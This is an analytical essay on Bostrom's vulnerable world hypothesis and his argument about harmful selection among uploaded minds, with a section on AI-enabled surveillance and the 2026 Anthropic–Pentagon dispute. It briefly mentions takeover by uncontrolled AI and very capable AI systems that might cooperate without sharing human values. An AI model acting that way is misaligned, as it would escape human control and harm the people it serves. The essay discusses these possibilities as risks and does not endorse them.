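Bostrom writes that if the system cost about 140 dollars per person per year, it could monitor everyone on Earth for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The 140 dollars is an assumed price, not an estimate.

We can check the arithmetic against the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), which gives world output at market exchange rates and at purchasing power parity (PPP). PPP adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The shares below assume 7.8 billion people in 2019 and 8.3 billion in 2026.

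| Year and measure | World output, trillion dollars | Share needed at $140 a person |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, market rates | 88.5 | 1.2 per cent |
| 2019, PPP | 140.6 | 0.8 per cent |
| 2026, market rates | 126.3 | 0.9 per cent |
| 2026, PPP | 222.8 | 0.5 per cent |

The claim was therefore true at purchasing power parity when the paper came out, but slightly too optimistic at market rates. The World Bank's *The size of the world economy in 2019* put output that year at 133 trillion dollars at purchasing power parity, which also gives a share of about 0.8 per cent. On the IMF's projections for 2026, the claim is true on both measures, partly because 140 dollars buys less than it did in 2019. Market rates are the better guide to the price of imported cameras and computers, and purchasing power parity to the wages of local officers.

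The cost as a share of national output would also vary widely between countries. In Madagascar, 140 dollars a person would be more than a fifth of output, so richer countries would have to pay for much of the system there.

The cost would depend heavily on how often the software issued an alert. If an officer needs five minutes for each alert and works 2,000 hours a year, about 350,000 officers could review one alert per person per year worldwide. One alert per person per day would require about 126 million officers. Even if the whole budget of 1.16 trillion dollars went on their pay, each would get about 9,200 dollars, with nothing left for tags or computers. The claim that the system is affordable therefore depends on the software rarely sending harmless behaviour to a human.

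Bostrom thinks that at 140 dollars a person the system would probably pay for itself, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and so cut spending on police, courts and prisons. He gives no figures for these savings. He adds that greater trust between strangers might allow useful activities that fear of crime now discourages.

### Why policing is not enough

Policing within countries leaves two problems unsolved. One is that a state may refuse to do it. If a single release of a disease could kill billions, a country that didn't monitor its people would endanger everyone else. Bostrom says that such a country would be "a delinquent member of the international community", even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy and was otherwise well governed. He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Protection against the worst Type-1 dangers would therefore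 require every country to take part, and only strong global governance could ensure that they all did.

States themselves may also be the danger. In a Type-2a vulnerability, governments have reasons to use a devastating weapon even if they control their own citizens perfectly. Effective global governance could ban the weapon and inspect every country for violations. A global institution might also keep some nuclear weapons so that a state would gain no advantage by secretly rebuilding its arsenal.

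Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on modern governments' power to tax, conscript and persuade their populations. Better surveillance might help states check that others were keeping arms treaties. But he concedes it is equally plausible that, without a reliable way to settle international disputes, stronger policing at home would create or worsen Type-2a dangers.

Bostrom observes that states' ability to monitor their citizens is growing much faster than global governance. If he is right, and if preventive policing could make war between states more dangerous, then policing is arriving before the global governance that could prevent such wars. That is a reason to be wary of building up policing first, even for someone who accepts the case for both remedies.

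Type-2b vulnerabilities usually don't need intrusive policing. Dangerous emissions build up slowly, so governments can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. The hard part is getting every state to make and enforce the rules. But Bostrom also imagines a "runaway mob" that keeps growing because it kills everyone it meets who refuses to join. If an invention helped criminal organizations grow in a similar way, governments might need much stronger surveillance to control it.

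Neither remedy deals well with a pure Type-0 vulnerability, because a world authority that relied on the same mistaken calculation would also let the dangerous experiment go ahead. It could stop reckless imitators from repeating the experiment, but that wouldn't help if the first attempt had already destroyed the planet. Bostrom also allows that leaders with extensive surveillance powers might be more prone to foolish decisions like this.

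The table summarizes the match between remedies and types. Its first column and last row go somewhat beyond what Bostrom spells out.

| Type of vulnerability | Restricting technology | Changing motives | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1: mass destruction becomes easy | Buys time | Helps while few people have access | Main remedy | Makes every state police |
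| Type-2a: powerful actors have reason to attack | Works if rivals hold back too | Helps, since few actors matter | May help check treaties, or may increase the danger | Main remedy |
| Type-2b: many small harms add up | Works if a harmless alternative arrives in time | Helps little | Ordinary enforcement is usually enough | Main remedy |
| Type-0: hidden risk of accident | Caution can help | Helps little | Helps little | Can stop imitators, but not a shared error |

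Global governance has a larger role than preventive policing. It is the main remedy for two types of vulnerability, and it supports policing against Type-1, the only type for which policing is the main remedy. The Panopticon, a form of policing, still attracts more attention than any other part of the paper.

Bostrom's proposed global governance is also narrower than a full world government. It would need the power to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction, control the development of possible black balls and deal with the worst shared environmental problems. It would not need to make states cooperate on other matters, and it would not need to be fully legitimate. A single superpower would be enough if it could force its solution on everyone else in an emergency. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer a democratic authority to a dominant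 empire.

### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build whatever is needed after a black ball appears. Governments would have to agree that the danger was real, negotiate a response and set up the institutions to carry it out. One reluctant country can delay an agreement for decades, and by the time it is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. Governments may also face Szilard's dilemma over how much to reveal.

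A surveillance system would also take years to build and make reliable, but governments might have only hours or days to respond to a threat. Bostrom imagines that a leading laboratory publishes a paper and, a week later, a blogger posts a simple way for anybody to use the result for mass destruction.

Bostrom therefore suggests a standby system. A state could build the cameras, software and response teams in advance without coming close to using them fully. This would meet his policing requirement for leaving the semi-anarchic condition, because that requirement depends on what a state is able to do.

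But Bostrom accepts that building a surveillance system carries a risk even if its builders never intend to use it against the public. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in homes that the authorities may switch on only with a warrant. The authorities might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would be a powerful tool for anyone who later wanted to abuse them. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later ruler would only need to turn the key.

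His suggested safeguard is "structured transparency", which limits both who can operate the system and what they can see. The system would need permission from several independent parties to operate. Each decision-maker would receive only the information needed for a legitimate purpose, with the rest removed or anonymized. For example, an investigator might learn whether a suspect had bought a certain chemical without learning where the suspect had been that week.

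Bostrom thinks there may be no fundamental obstacle to building a surveillance system that works well and is also "somewhat resistant" to misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this. A design can have faults that appear only after years of normal use, and a system with good safeguards may lead other states to build one without them. The scheme also depends on the parties remaining independent of one another, which cryptography cannot ensure.

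Bostrom offers two replies to the worry about totalitarianism. The first is that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk, if the alternative is a hasty and less well-meant project begun in a panic. This is plausible if some state is going to build such a system sooner or later, but much less so if the careful project is what makes the system possible. The second is that protection against Type-1 threats might be worth even a real increase in the risk of totalitarianism. That depends on how likely such threats are, which he does not claim to know.

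### What Bostrom concludes

Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis provides a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance, preventive policing and global governance, meaning a reason that other reasons may outweigh. He does not judge whether they do, and he does not recommend building the High-tech Panopticon, although people often read the paper as a proposal to build it. He says the Orwellian name is deliberate, to remind readers of all the ways in which people could use such a system.

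The paper's more immediate suggestions are much milder. Governments could track important biological materials and equipment, run background checks on people in certain laboratories, and require suppliers to know who their customers are. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine to do it. Whistleblowers could have better protection, and research funders could consider whether the results would make biological terrorism easier.

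The misreading does have some basis in the paper. Bostrom writes in the summary that a general capacity to deal with Type-1 inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He warns that milder measures would protect against only some dangers, perhaps temporarily, and he asks readers with influence to consider that fundamental changes may be the only general solution. But while he claims that such surveillance may be necessary for full protection, he doesn't claim that the protection justifies the surveillance, so someone can accept his whole argument and still prefer to live with part of the risk.

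The reason he gives supports only the ability to stop acts that almost everyone strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. It does not support more surveillance in general, except where that helps to create this ability.

### AI surveillance in 2026

No state makes its whole population wear cameras. The advance that has caused most concern in the United States is in analysing existing records. In a statement of 26 February 2026, Anthropic pointed out that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but powerful AI can combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) added that federal law puts few limits on what the government may do with data it buys.

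The Spokesman-Review reported that critics, including civil rights groups and Democratic members of Congress, say language models allow surveillance at a previously impossible scale and speed. Experts told Nazzaro (2026), in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, that AI and the Trump administration's extensive collection of personal data together create new threats to privacy.

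This is progress towards only part of Bostrom's system. Software that combines records can show whom a person knows and where they go, but not what they are doing with their hands, and it does not send anyone to stop them. It is probably more useful for tracking political opponents, whose contacts and travel leave many traces, than for catching a lone attacker who works at home with ordinary materials. A state could therefore create much of the Panopticon's danger while gaining little of its protection.

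Anthropic's statement was part of a dispute with the Pentagon over who decides how the government may use AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026), the dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Defense Department wanted to add Claude models to its internal platform GenAI.mil. Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for building autonomous weapons, and the department asked for wording that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic supported lawful foreign intelligence work but would not drop the two restrictions. According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance.

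The two positions are closer than they sound, since the Pentagon may have had no such plans. But a promise to obey the law offers little protection if the law allows the government to buy and combine the records, which is why Anthropic argued for keeping the restriction in the contract.

The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In late August Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company and called the Pentagon's action "illegal and baseless". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, made under a different law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The vote was 2-1. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the company wanted all the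 court's judges to reconsider. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they probably would, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute is a small practical test of structured transparency. Anthropic was in effect claiming to be one of the independent parties whose permission a surveillance system would need. The government treated that claim as a reason to stop buying from the company, and it had other suppliers. In March 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not explicitly prohibit the government from buying Americans' data in this way. A private company's refusal is a weak safeguard if the state can replace the company, so any party whose consent is meant to limit surveillance would need a legal right to withhold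 it.

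## The argument for suppressing harmful selection

Bostrom's older argument, in *The Future of Human Evolution*, concerns a gradual disaster, unlike the sudden ones that preventive policing and arms control address. In this scenario, harmful selection removes everything people value while the economy keeps growing. He thinks there is no strong evidence that this will or won't happen.

### Why past progress is weak evidence

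Evolution began with unconscious cells and eventually produced creatures with minds, language and reason. In the past few centuries, technology has given billions of people longer and richer lives. Some people take this record as a good reason to expect further improvement. Bostrom calls this the "Panglossian view", after Dr Pangloss, the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*.

One of his objections is that the record may be luck. Even if life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, everyone able to consider the question would live on one of the others and look back on billions of years of success. They would see the same thing if life almost never died out, so we can't tell from the record which is true.

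This weakens the evidence from biology more than the evidence from recent history. If living standards had stayed flat since 1700, people would still have been around to notice, so luck of this kind doesn't explain why they rose. Bostrom's other objection applies to both kinds of evidence. A trend can have solid causes and still end when those causes change, and most of his paper is about how that might happen.

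### Two worlds that competition could produce

In Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers scenario, people learn to scan a brain in detail and run the mind on a computer as an "upload", which can copy itself. Engineers also learn to separate the parts of a mind that do arithmetic or use language, and to connect them to parts of other minds. An upload that buys its arithmetic from a specialist firm works more efficiently than one that does its own. Later it buys its language skills too, and eventually it pays a specialist module to make the decisions about its own life. Uploads are free to keep doing their own thinking, but this takes time, and those that do gradually lose ground to those that outsource.

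The economy that remains may contain structures far more intelligent than anything alive today, none of them conscious. Bostrom calls this an "uninhabited society" and worries that nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological brains, since he thinks a conscious mind matters equally whether it runs on neurons or on silicon.

The scenario depends on human-like minds being inefficient once engineers can rearrange them freely. Bostrom allows that this may be false, because the parts of a mind may have to fit together so closely that the most efficient unit is roughly a whole person, but he sees no good reason to be confident that they do. The scenario also assumes that consciousness disappears when minds are taken apart and recombined, and nobody understands consciousness well enough to know whether it would.

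In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers stay conscious but stop doing anything worth doing for its own sake. Humour, love, games, art and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but in a different economy the activity that spreads fastest might be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", such as improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that useless pleasures would survive as a form of display. A peacock's tail attracts mates because only a healthy bird can carry such a burden, and poetry or dancing may partly work the same way. But uploads copy themselves and have no need to attract a mate. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would also establish its qualities more efficiently than a poem could. And much extravagant display has little value in itself. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl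 of north-western America, for example, rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of their own wealth.

### Why the present may be an exception

A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm to every sperm bank that would take it. Hardly anyone does, because people mostly want sex, love and a few children to raise, and contraception lets them satisfy those desires without having large families. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our desires evolved in conditions that no longer exist and don't maximize reproduction today.

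He expects that people's desires would adapt if technology and society stayed the same for long enough. People might evolve a direct wish for many children or an instinctive dislike of birth control. Culture could raise fertility faster than genes. His example is the Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control, whose women had an average of nine children according to a 1953 study.

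The disequilibrium also helps explain why people are rich. Average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population, and it has done so for two centuries because people have fewer children than they could and because children take years to grow up. Uploads could be copied without pregnancy or childhood, so their population could double in days, faster than any economy could grow. A government that guaranteed every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt, and even settlers spreading through space at the speed of light could not gather resources as fast as unlimited copying would consume them. Without limits on copying, average income would fall until most uploads could barely afford to exist.

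Leisure and spare money allow people today to pursue things that don't help them spread. If Bostrom is right, both depend on a gap between income and population that technology could close quite suddenly.

### What it means to lose the competition

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for beings that keep their consciousness and their interest in activities worth doing for their own sake. He distinguishes two ways they could lose. They might become extinct as competitors gradually took their resources. Or they might survive forever, perhaps in the same numbers as before, while their share of the world's population and wealth fell towards zero.

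Bostrom doubts that a shrinking minority could protect its property indefinitely. Even if it could, he thinks the outcome would be a disaster, because the competitors would use up matter, energy and space that could have supported good lives.

That judgement is open to dispute. Someone who cares more that good lives continue than about how much of the universe they fill could be content with a small, secure community. Eudaemonic agents could also grow richer as their share falls. If they went from owning everything to owning a tenth of an economy a hundred times larger, they would be ten times richer. Bostrom accepts this point, and notes that property-owning robots without feelings could leave eudaemonic agents better off. The decline in share is therefore harmful only if competitors take resources from eudaemonic agents or claim resources that these agents would otherwise have reached.

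### How fast a small advantage adds up

The speed of this process depends on the difference between two growth rates. Suppose a fast-spreading type grows at a rate *f* and a eudaemonic type at a lower rate *g*. After *t* years the ratio between them has grown by a factor of e^((*f* − *g*)*t*). If *p* is the fast type's share of the total, *p₀* its share at the start and *s* the difference *f* − *g*, then:

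ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = ln[*p₀* / (1 − *p₀*)] + *s* × *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which rises by the same amount every year. A type with 0.1 per cent of the total has odds of 1 to 999, whose logarithm is about −6.9, and a type with half the total has even odds, whose logarithm is 0. The fast type therefore grows from 0.1 per cent to half when *s* × *t* reaches about 6.9.

| Yearly growth advantage | Years from 0.1 per cent to half | Years from one in a million to half |
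|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 6,900 | 13,800 |
| 1 per cent | 690 | 1,380 |
| 10 per cent | 69 | 138 |

The change is easy to overlook at first. With a 1 per cent annual advantage, a type that starts at 0.1 per cent of the total has only 2 per cent after 300 years, but 96 per cent after 1,000. A type that starts a thousand times rarer takes only about twice as long to reach a majority.

Uploads could go through the same process much faster. If one kind doubled every 10 days and another every 11, the faster kind would go from 0.1 per cent of the population to half in about three years. They would run out of room long before then if nothing slowed them down. But the change in share depends only on the difference between the growth rates, so the faster kind would keep gaining after the population stopped growing, provided the difference lasted.

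The argument depends on that last condition. An advantage that disappears or reverses after a century has little effect, and there are few historical examples of a growth difference that stayed constant for many centuries.

### Changing what pays

Bostrom considers two ways to protect eudaemonic agents. One is to stop competing types from appearing. Copying errors are a small problem, because uploads could check every copy against the original before running it. But new types can also appear when minds exchange modules, improve themselves, learn or pick up new ideas. Preventing this would require a static society that banned experiments and reorganization, which Bostrom considers undesirable in itself.

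It would also be too late. Some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times and give up leisure to spread further. They would have to vanish from the population, and Bostrom sees no ethical way to make that happen. The table supports him, since reducing their number a thousandfold would only double the time they needed. But he favours narrower laws against clear dangers, such as a ban on building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

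The other way is to change which traits help an agent spread, so that eudaemonic traits do. Bostrom rejects the complaint that this would mean propping up the weak. Laws and institutions already help determine who prospers, so nobody is fit or unfit independently of them. Success at spreading also doesn't make anyone more deserving. A plague that killed every mammal would be fitter than the mammals, but the outcome would still be a disaster.

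Bostrom prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidizing eudaemonic minds to banning outsourcing. A ban would be expensive, because outsourcing is by assumption the most efficient way to do many jobs. Under his policy, agents would outsource only where the gain was greatest. He also suggests limiting what non-eudaemonic agents may own and banning the most dangerous types.

Suppose the wealth of eudaemonic agents grows by 5 per cent a year and that of their competitors by 6 per cent. A yearly levy of 1 per cent on the competitors' wealth, or about 17 per cent of their returns, cancels the advantage. If the government pays the proceeds to the eudaemonic agents, it can charge less. The necessary levy is then *s* × (1 − *p*), where *s* is the difference in growth rates and *p* is the competitors' share of all wealth. This is 0.5 per cent when each side owns half the wealth and 0.1 per cent when the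 competitors own nine-tenths. The rate falls as the competitors' share grows because the eudaemonic agents receive a larger subsidy relative to their wealth. But by then the government is taxing the owners of nine-tenths of the world's wealth, who have the means to resist.

Bostrom gives three reasons why eudaemonic lives might not survive without government help, even if people value them and can pay for them as they pay for holidays. Richer competitors could steal from eudaemonic agents or influence lawmakers against them. Some eudaemonic agents, or their descendants, might lose their values, and the market does nothing to replace those who do. Lastly, the survival of such lives is a public good. A million people may all want it, but each knows that their own contribution will make almost no difference.

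### Why selection returns between rivals

A country that adopts this policy alone ends selection among its own citizens but loses the same competition to a rival that allows it. Suppose one country uses taxes and subsidies to keep its wealth evenly divided between the two types. Its economy grows by 5.5 per cent a year, while a rival that lets the efficient type take over grows by nearly 6 per cent. By the same arithmetic, if they start at equal size, the first country's share of their combined economy falls from a half to 1 per cent in about 920 years.

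This is why Bostrom holds that only a singleton can control evolution. He adds that the pressure may have effects at once, even if the losses would take centuries, because a government that can foresee its own decline may abandon its policy early.

Bostrom also considers what would happen without a singleton. There might be a war over resources, but the two types of agent would probably not fight on opposite sides. Advanced agents might be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance, for instance by letting others scan their minds. Some eudaemonic agents could then bargain their way into the winning alliance and be safe from then on, even if nobody had planned for their survival. But a permanent alliance with no rivals is itself a singleton, and Bostrom would rather create one without the war.

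The argument assumes that a rival's growth is a threat. Bostrom's paper contains little about strong defensive advantage, which would let a slower-growing country ignore its neighbour's size.

### Assadi's evolutionary future

Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The result may be good or bad. The definition excludes competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections or a regulated market.

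His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from an area of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. But early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it.

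Assadi describes how each of his three escapes from such a future might work:

- **World government.** A government with a monopoly on force could ban practices that bring an advantage but lead somewhere nobody wants to go. States might form one voluntarily, or one of them might conquer the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and a similar spurt could take a country that already has 15 per cent to an overwhelming lead.
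- **Strong multilateral coordination.** Independent actors can sometimes restrain themselves. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, stopped overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for numbered fishing spots and moving along one spot each day. They watched each other, and no outside power enforced the rules.
- **Strong defensive advantage.** Before ships could reach them, hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life while farmers took over most good land elsewhere.

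Each of these could fail. A world government that lasted a million years and then broke up would have controlled only a small part of the future. Coordination between states depends on trust, which technology could strengthen or weaken. Better lie detectors might help leaders prove their intentions, and rivals might build machines together to enforce their treaties. But in a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write warhead-checking software that appeared correct but secretly gave false results. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a state could use such a program to claim credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

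### A lower bound on the risk

Assadi uses the three escapes to set a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. If that future is inevitable when all three fail, it is at least as probable as all three failing. The probability that all three fail is the chance of no world government, multiplied by the chance of no strong coordination given no world government, multiplied by the chance of no strong defensive advantage given neither of the others. He gives no figures of his own, so the ones below are only illustrations.

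| Outlook | No world government | No strong coordination | No defensive advantage | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful about all three | 70 per cent | 70 per cent | 70 per cent | 34 per cent |
| Confident about defence only | 70 per cent | 70 per cent | 20 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Expects a world government | 10 per cent | 70 per cent | 70 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Confident about all three | 20 per cent | 20 per cent | 20 per cent | 0.8 per cent |

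Anyone who puts the risk below 1 per cent must therefore be about 80 per cent sure of each escape, or nearly certain of one. Assadi wants the exercise to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility.

The probabilities being multiplied have to be conditional, which tends to raise the result. A world that had failed to form a world government would probably also be one in which states found it hard to trust each other, so treating the estimates as independent would make the risk look too small. Assadi also lowers the figure to allow for human extinction or a takeover by uncontrolled AI. If the chance of one or the other is 20 per cent, the figure falls from 34 to 27 per cent.

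The calculation's weakest assumption is that an evolutionary future is inevitable without the three escapes. If unrestrained competition led to an unchosen world only half the time, the 34 per cent would fall to 17. The result also doesn't show what anyone can do about such a future. Assadi observes that if competition shapes history more than decisions do, we should doubt our ability to stop it by making good decisions.

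### Whether uncompetitive practices can last

Modern societies keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi mentions that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Some features of constitutions and religions have also lasted for centuries without obviously helping anyone compete. If selection were as strong as Bostrom fears, one might expect it to have removed these practices.

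Assadi gives two reasons not to draw that conclusion. First, people can sustain such practices because they live far above subsistence, which may not last once growth reaches its physical limits. Second, technology has been changing too fast for selection to have its full effect, so what helped a country in 1850 may not have helped it in 1950. Under the formula, a 1 per cent advantage that lasts for a century multiplies the odds by only 2.7, which takes a practice from 10 per cent of the world to 23 per cent. If the advantage then reverses for a century, the practice returns to 10 per cent. Harmful selection would therefore become dangerous mainly after technological change had slowed, or once generations had become very short.

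This explanation makes the survival of uncompetitive practices weak evidence against Bostrom, but it also leaves little recent evidence for his view. A religious group that began as one person in a million and grew 4 per cent a year faster than everyone else would make up half of humanity in about 345 years. Large families alone could produce roughly that difference in growth. But birth rates change and children leave, so groups seldom keep up such a lead. The argument is much stronger for uploads or other digital minds than for humans, because digital minds could pass on their traits exactly.

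Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, calls the present an "age of spandrels", meaning that most of what happens now is a by-product of tendencies we inherited and has little effect on who survives. Like Bostrom, he thinks that competition for scarce resources could return. But he distrusts theoretical arguments for any dramatic change, because it is often easy to construct equally convincing arguments for the opposite conclusion. He starts by assuming that the balance between selfish and altruistic forces will stay roughly as it is among powerful people today.

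### Whether good values have to lose

The growth gap in the calculation comes from what eudaemonic agents spend on living well. If both types earn 6 per cent a year and the eudaemonic type spends a sixth of its earnings on music and friendship, it grows by 5 per cent. But it could grow as fast as the other type by reinvesting everything until the competition was over, and enjoy its wealth afterwards.

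The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this reply in a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?* He discusses the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term he takes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It holds that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy their rivals' strategies. On this assumption, someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with paperclips would behave identically until the end, when each would use the resources they had gathered for their own goal.

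An agent that patiently puts off enjoyment for 500 years still spends those years in something like the All-Work-And-No-Fun world. The time for enjoyment also never comes unless the competition ends at some point. Assadi suggests that this time might come once groups with good values are safe from attack, but only if they are willing to give up present pleasures for benefits in the distant future.

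Tomasik accepts that such patient altruists could survive, but he expects them to remain a minority. Corporations and governments also plan carefully, and selfish people who expected to live for billions of years would care about the distant future too. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Robin Hanson says that people who prefer to satisfy their present values must accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a declining share of future behaviour.

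Carlsmith's hardest case is a type of agent he calls "locusts", which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Unlike a paperclip maker, which would keep a galaxy's resources for paperclips, a locust would burn the galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Competitors who want the resources for something else can't copy this strategy without giving up what they were competing for. Agents with good values may have other handicaps too, for example if they refuse to lie or steal, take time to reflect, or have frail human beings to protect.

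Carlsmith distinguishes this problem from races that every participant would prefer to avoid. Hanson's race to colonize the stars is one of these if all the colonists would rather travel more slowly and waste less, since an agreement would then make each of them better off. But nobody can offer a locust anything in return for slowing down, because it wants speed. Voluntary coordination, one of Assadi's three escapes, therefore helps with races that everyone wants to avoid but fails against locusts, unless everyone else is strong enough to contain them by force.

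It is uncertain whether locusts would win. Carlsmith admits that it is "a little cheat-sy" to pick the worst competitor from all possible value systems, since nothing like it may ever arise. A commenter on the talk thought there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, which would limit what locusts could take. *Space races*, a paper from Bostrom's former institute, questions whether selection would have enough time. In Hanson's model, colonists make short journeys over many generations, but settlers who travel very long distances would pass through only a few generations. An advantage of 10 per cent per generation multiplies the odds by nearly 14,000 after a hundred generations, but by only 1.33 after three.

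### Whether competition can produce good values

Some writers think the argument has the relationship between competition and value backwards. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the text of a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge points out that human values came out of harsh competition. Kindness and friendship help groups cooperate, and groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. Curiosity and play help animals learn. Anger leads people to punish cheats.

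Competition also does not always end with one type taking over. Plankton compete fiercely for resources in a fairly uniform ocean, yet they are extremely diverse. When one species becomes common, others do better by specializing against it, so its advantage shrinks. The growth calculation leaves this out, because it assumes that an advantage stays the same however common its owner becomes. If the fast type's advantage fell to zero when it reached 30 per cent, it would stop spreading, and eudaemonic agents would keep most of what they had.

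But Millidge also lists the conditions under which competition produces values like ours, and AI systems might not meet them. The agents must have roughly equal power, interact repeatedly, remember how others behaved and communicate well. They must also have limited computing power, because rules such as "do not steal" are shortcuts for beings who can't calculate when stealing would benefit them. Very capable AI systems might calculate every case. They might also read each other's minds so reliably that they wouldn't need trust, or merge instead of cooperating.

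A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the talk goes further and argues that a sufficiently capable AI could cooperate, explore and play whenever it was useful without caring about friendship or curiosity. That would be enough for Bostrom's scenarios, because cooperation would survive for its usefulness while the feelings that make it valuable to us could disappear. Human history shows that competition can produce values worth having, but it did so in minds with limits that future minds may lack.

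Rough equality of power is also a problem for Bostrom's remedy. Millidge observes that a singleton would end this equality, since no coalition could check it. If competition between equals helps preserve good values, suppressing it removes one source of them, and the singleton's own values have to be good from the start.

### Whether an unchosen future would be bad

Assadi leaves this question for others to answer. Competition largely produced the modern world, which contains many good things. The descendants of those malnourished early farmers include people healthier and richer than any hunter-gatherer. But he sees no reason to expect a perfect match between what spreads and what is good. If the best possible future is vastly better than a fairly good one, even a small mismatch could mean an enormous loss.

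Carlsmith thinks a world of locusts might contain more of value than the name suggests. Locusts would need to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and solve new problems. If any intelligent agent that can reflect on itself is conscious, their world would at least contain experience. It would also still contain war. He compares it to nature, which some people admire and others find appalling. On balance, he thinks the best futures would need a good deal of restraint on competition, at least where locusts are concerned, despite the risks of imposing it.

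Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* starts from the view that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value. The essay adds that such futures aren't necessarily hard to reach. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight, and natural selection produced wings more than once because flying helped animals survive. In an evolutionary future nobody is aiming at a good world, so the relevant comparison is with wings, which gives grounds for hope only about the good things that help their owners spread.

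A chosen future could be bad too. Tomasik, whose main concern is suffering, would be more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition. But he warns that its rulers might run simulations of evolving life, which would involve pain, and that minds may suffer while they learn even without competition. A singleton that ended harmful selection would be able to protect good lives, but would do so only if its rulers wanted to.

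## Whether harmful selection is a kind of civilizational vulnerability

In a Type-2b vulnerability, many actors each do slight damage that adds up to the devastation of civilization. Harmful selection also works through many small steps that nobody intends as harm. If harmful selection is a Type-2b vulnerability, the vulnerable world hypothesis already contains Bostrom's older argument, and the two are not separate reasons for a world authority. Otherwise, a person could accept either argument and reject the other.

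### What the two problems have in common

The uploads in the Mindless Outsourcers scenario resemble the drivers and factory owners in Bostrom's story of extreme global warming. An upload that buys its arithmetic from a specialist firm saves time and does no noticeable harm. The harm appears only when nearly all uploads have outsourced nearly all their abilities. Bostrom expects free-riding to undermine support for eudaemonic lives, and free-riding also leads drivers to keep driving.

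Bostrom defines technology broadly enough to include institutions and ideologies, so his definition covers whatever might start harmful selection. The dangerous invention could be a machine that copies minds, a common standard that lets modules from different minds work together, or a creed that values output above everything else.

Bostrom also sketches a stricter, existential-risk version of his hypothesis, which says that at some level of technology an existential catastrophe happens by default. Such a catastrophe is either the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent blighting" of its potential for realizing value. A rich world with nobody conscious in it would be a clear case of blighting, but a more pleasant world might also qualify. Assadi borrows the term "value erosion" from the researcher Allan Dafoe for the existential risk that an evolutionary future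 may pose, and he points out that a future with some value would still count if it fell dramatically short of what was possible.

Even so, the existential-risk version does not automatically include harmful selection. It concerns what happens by default, and Bostrom sees no strong reason to believe or deny that harmful selection would happen by default.

A footnote in the 2019 paper brings the two arguments closer together. After saying that humanity has never drawn a black ball, Bostrom adds that other species may have done so, if evolutionary adaptations count as inventions. A species that adapts to a narrow niche may permanently lose the traits it would need elsewhere. Some spiders, for example, have evolved inbred social groups, and some flowering plants have switched to fertilizing themselves. Biologists have studied whether such changes, though advantageous at first, lead to extinction.

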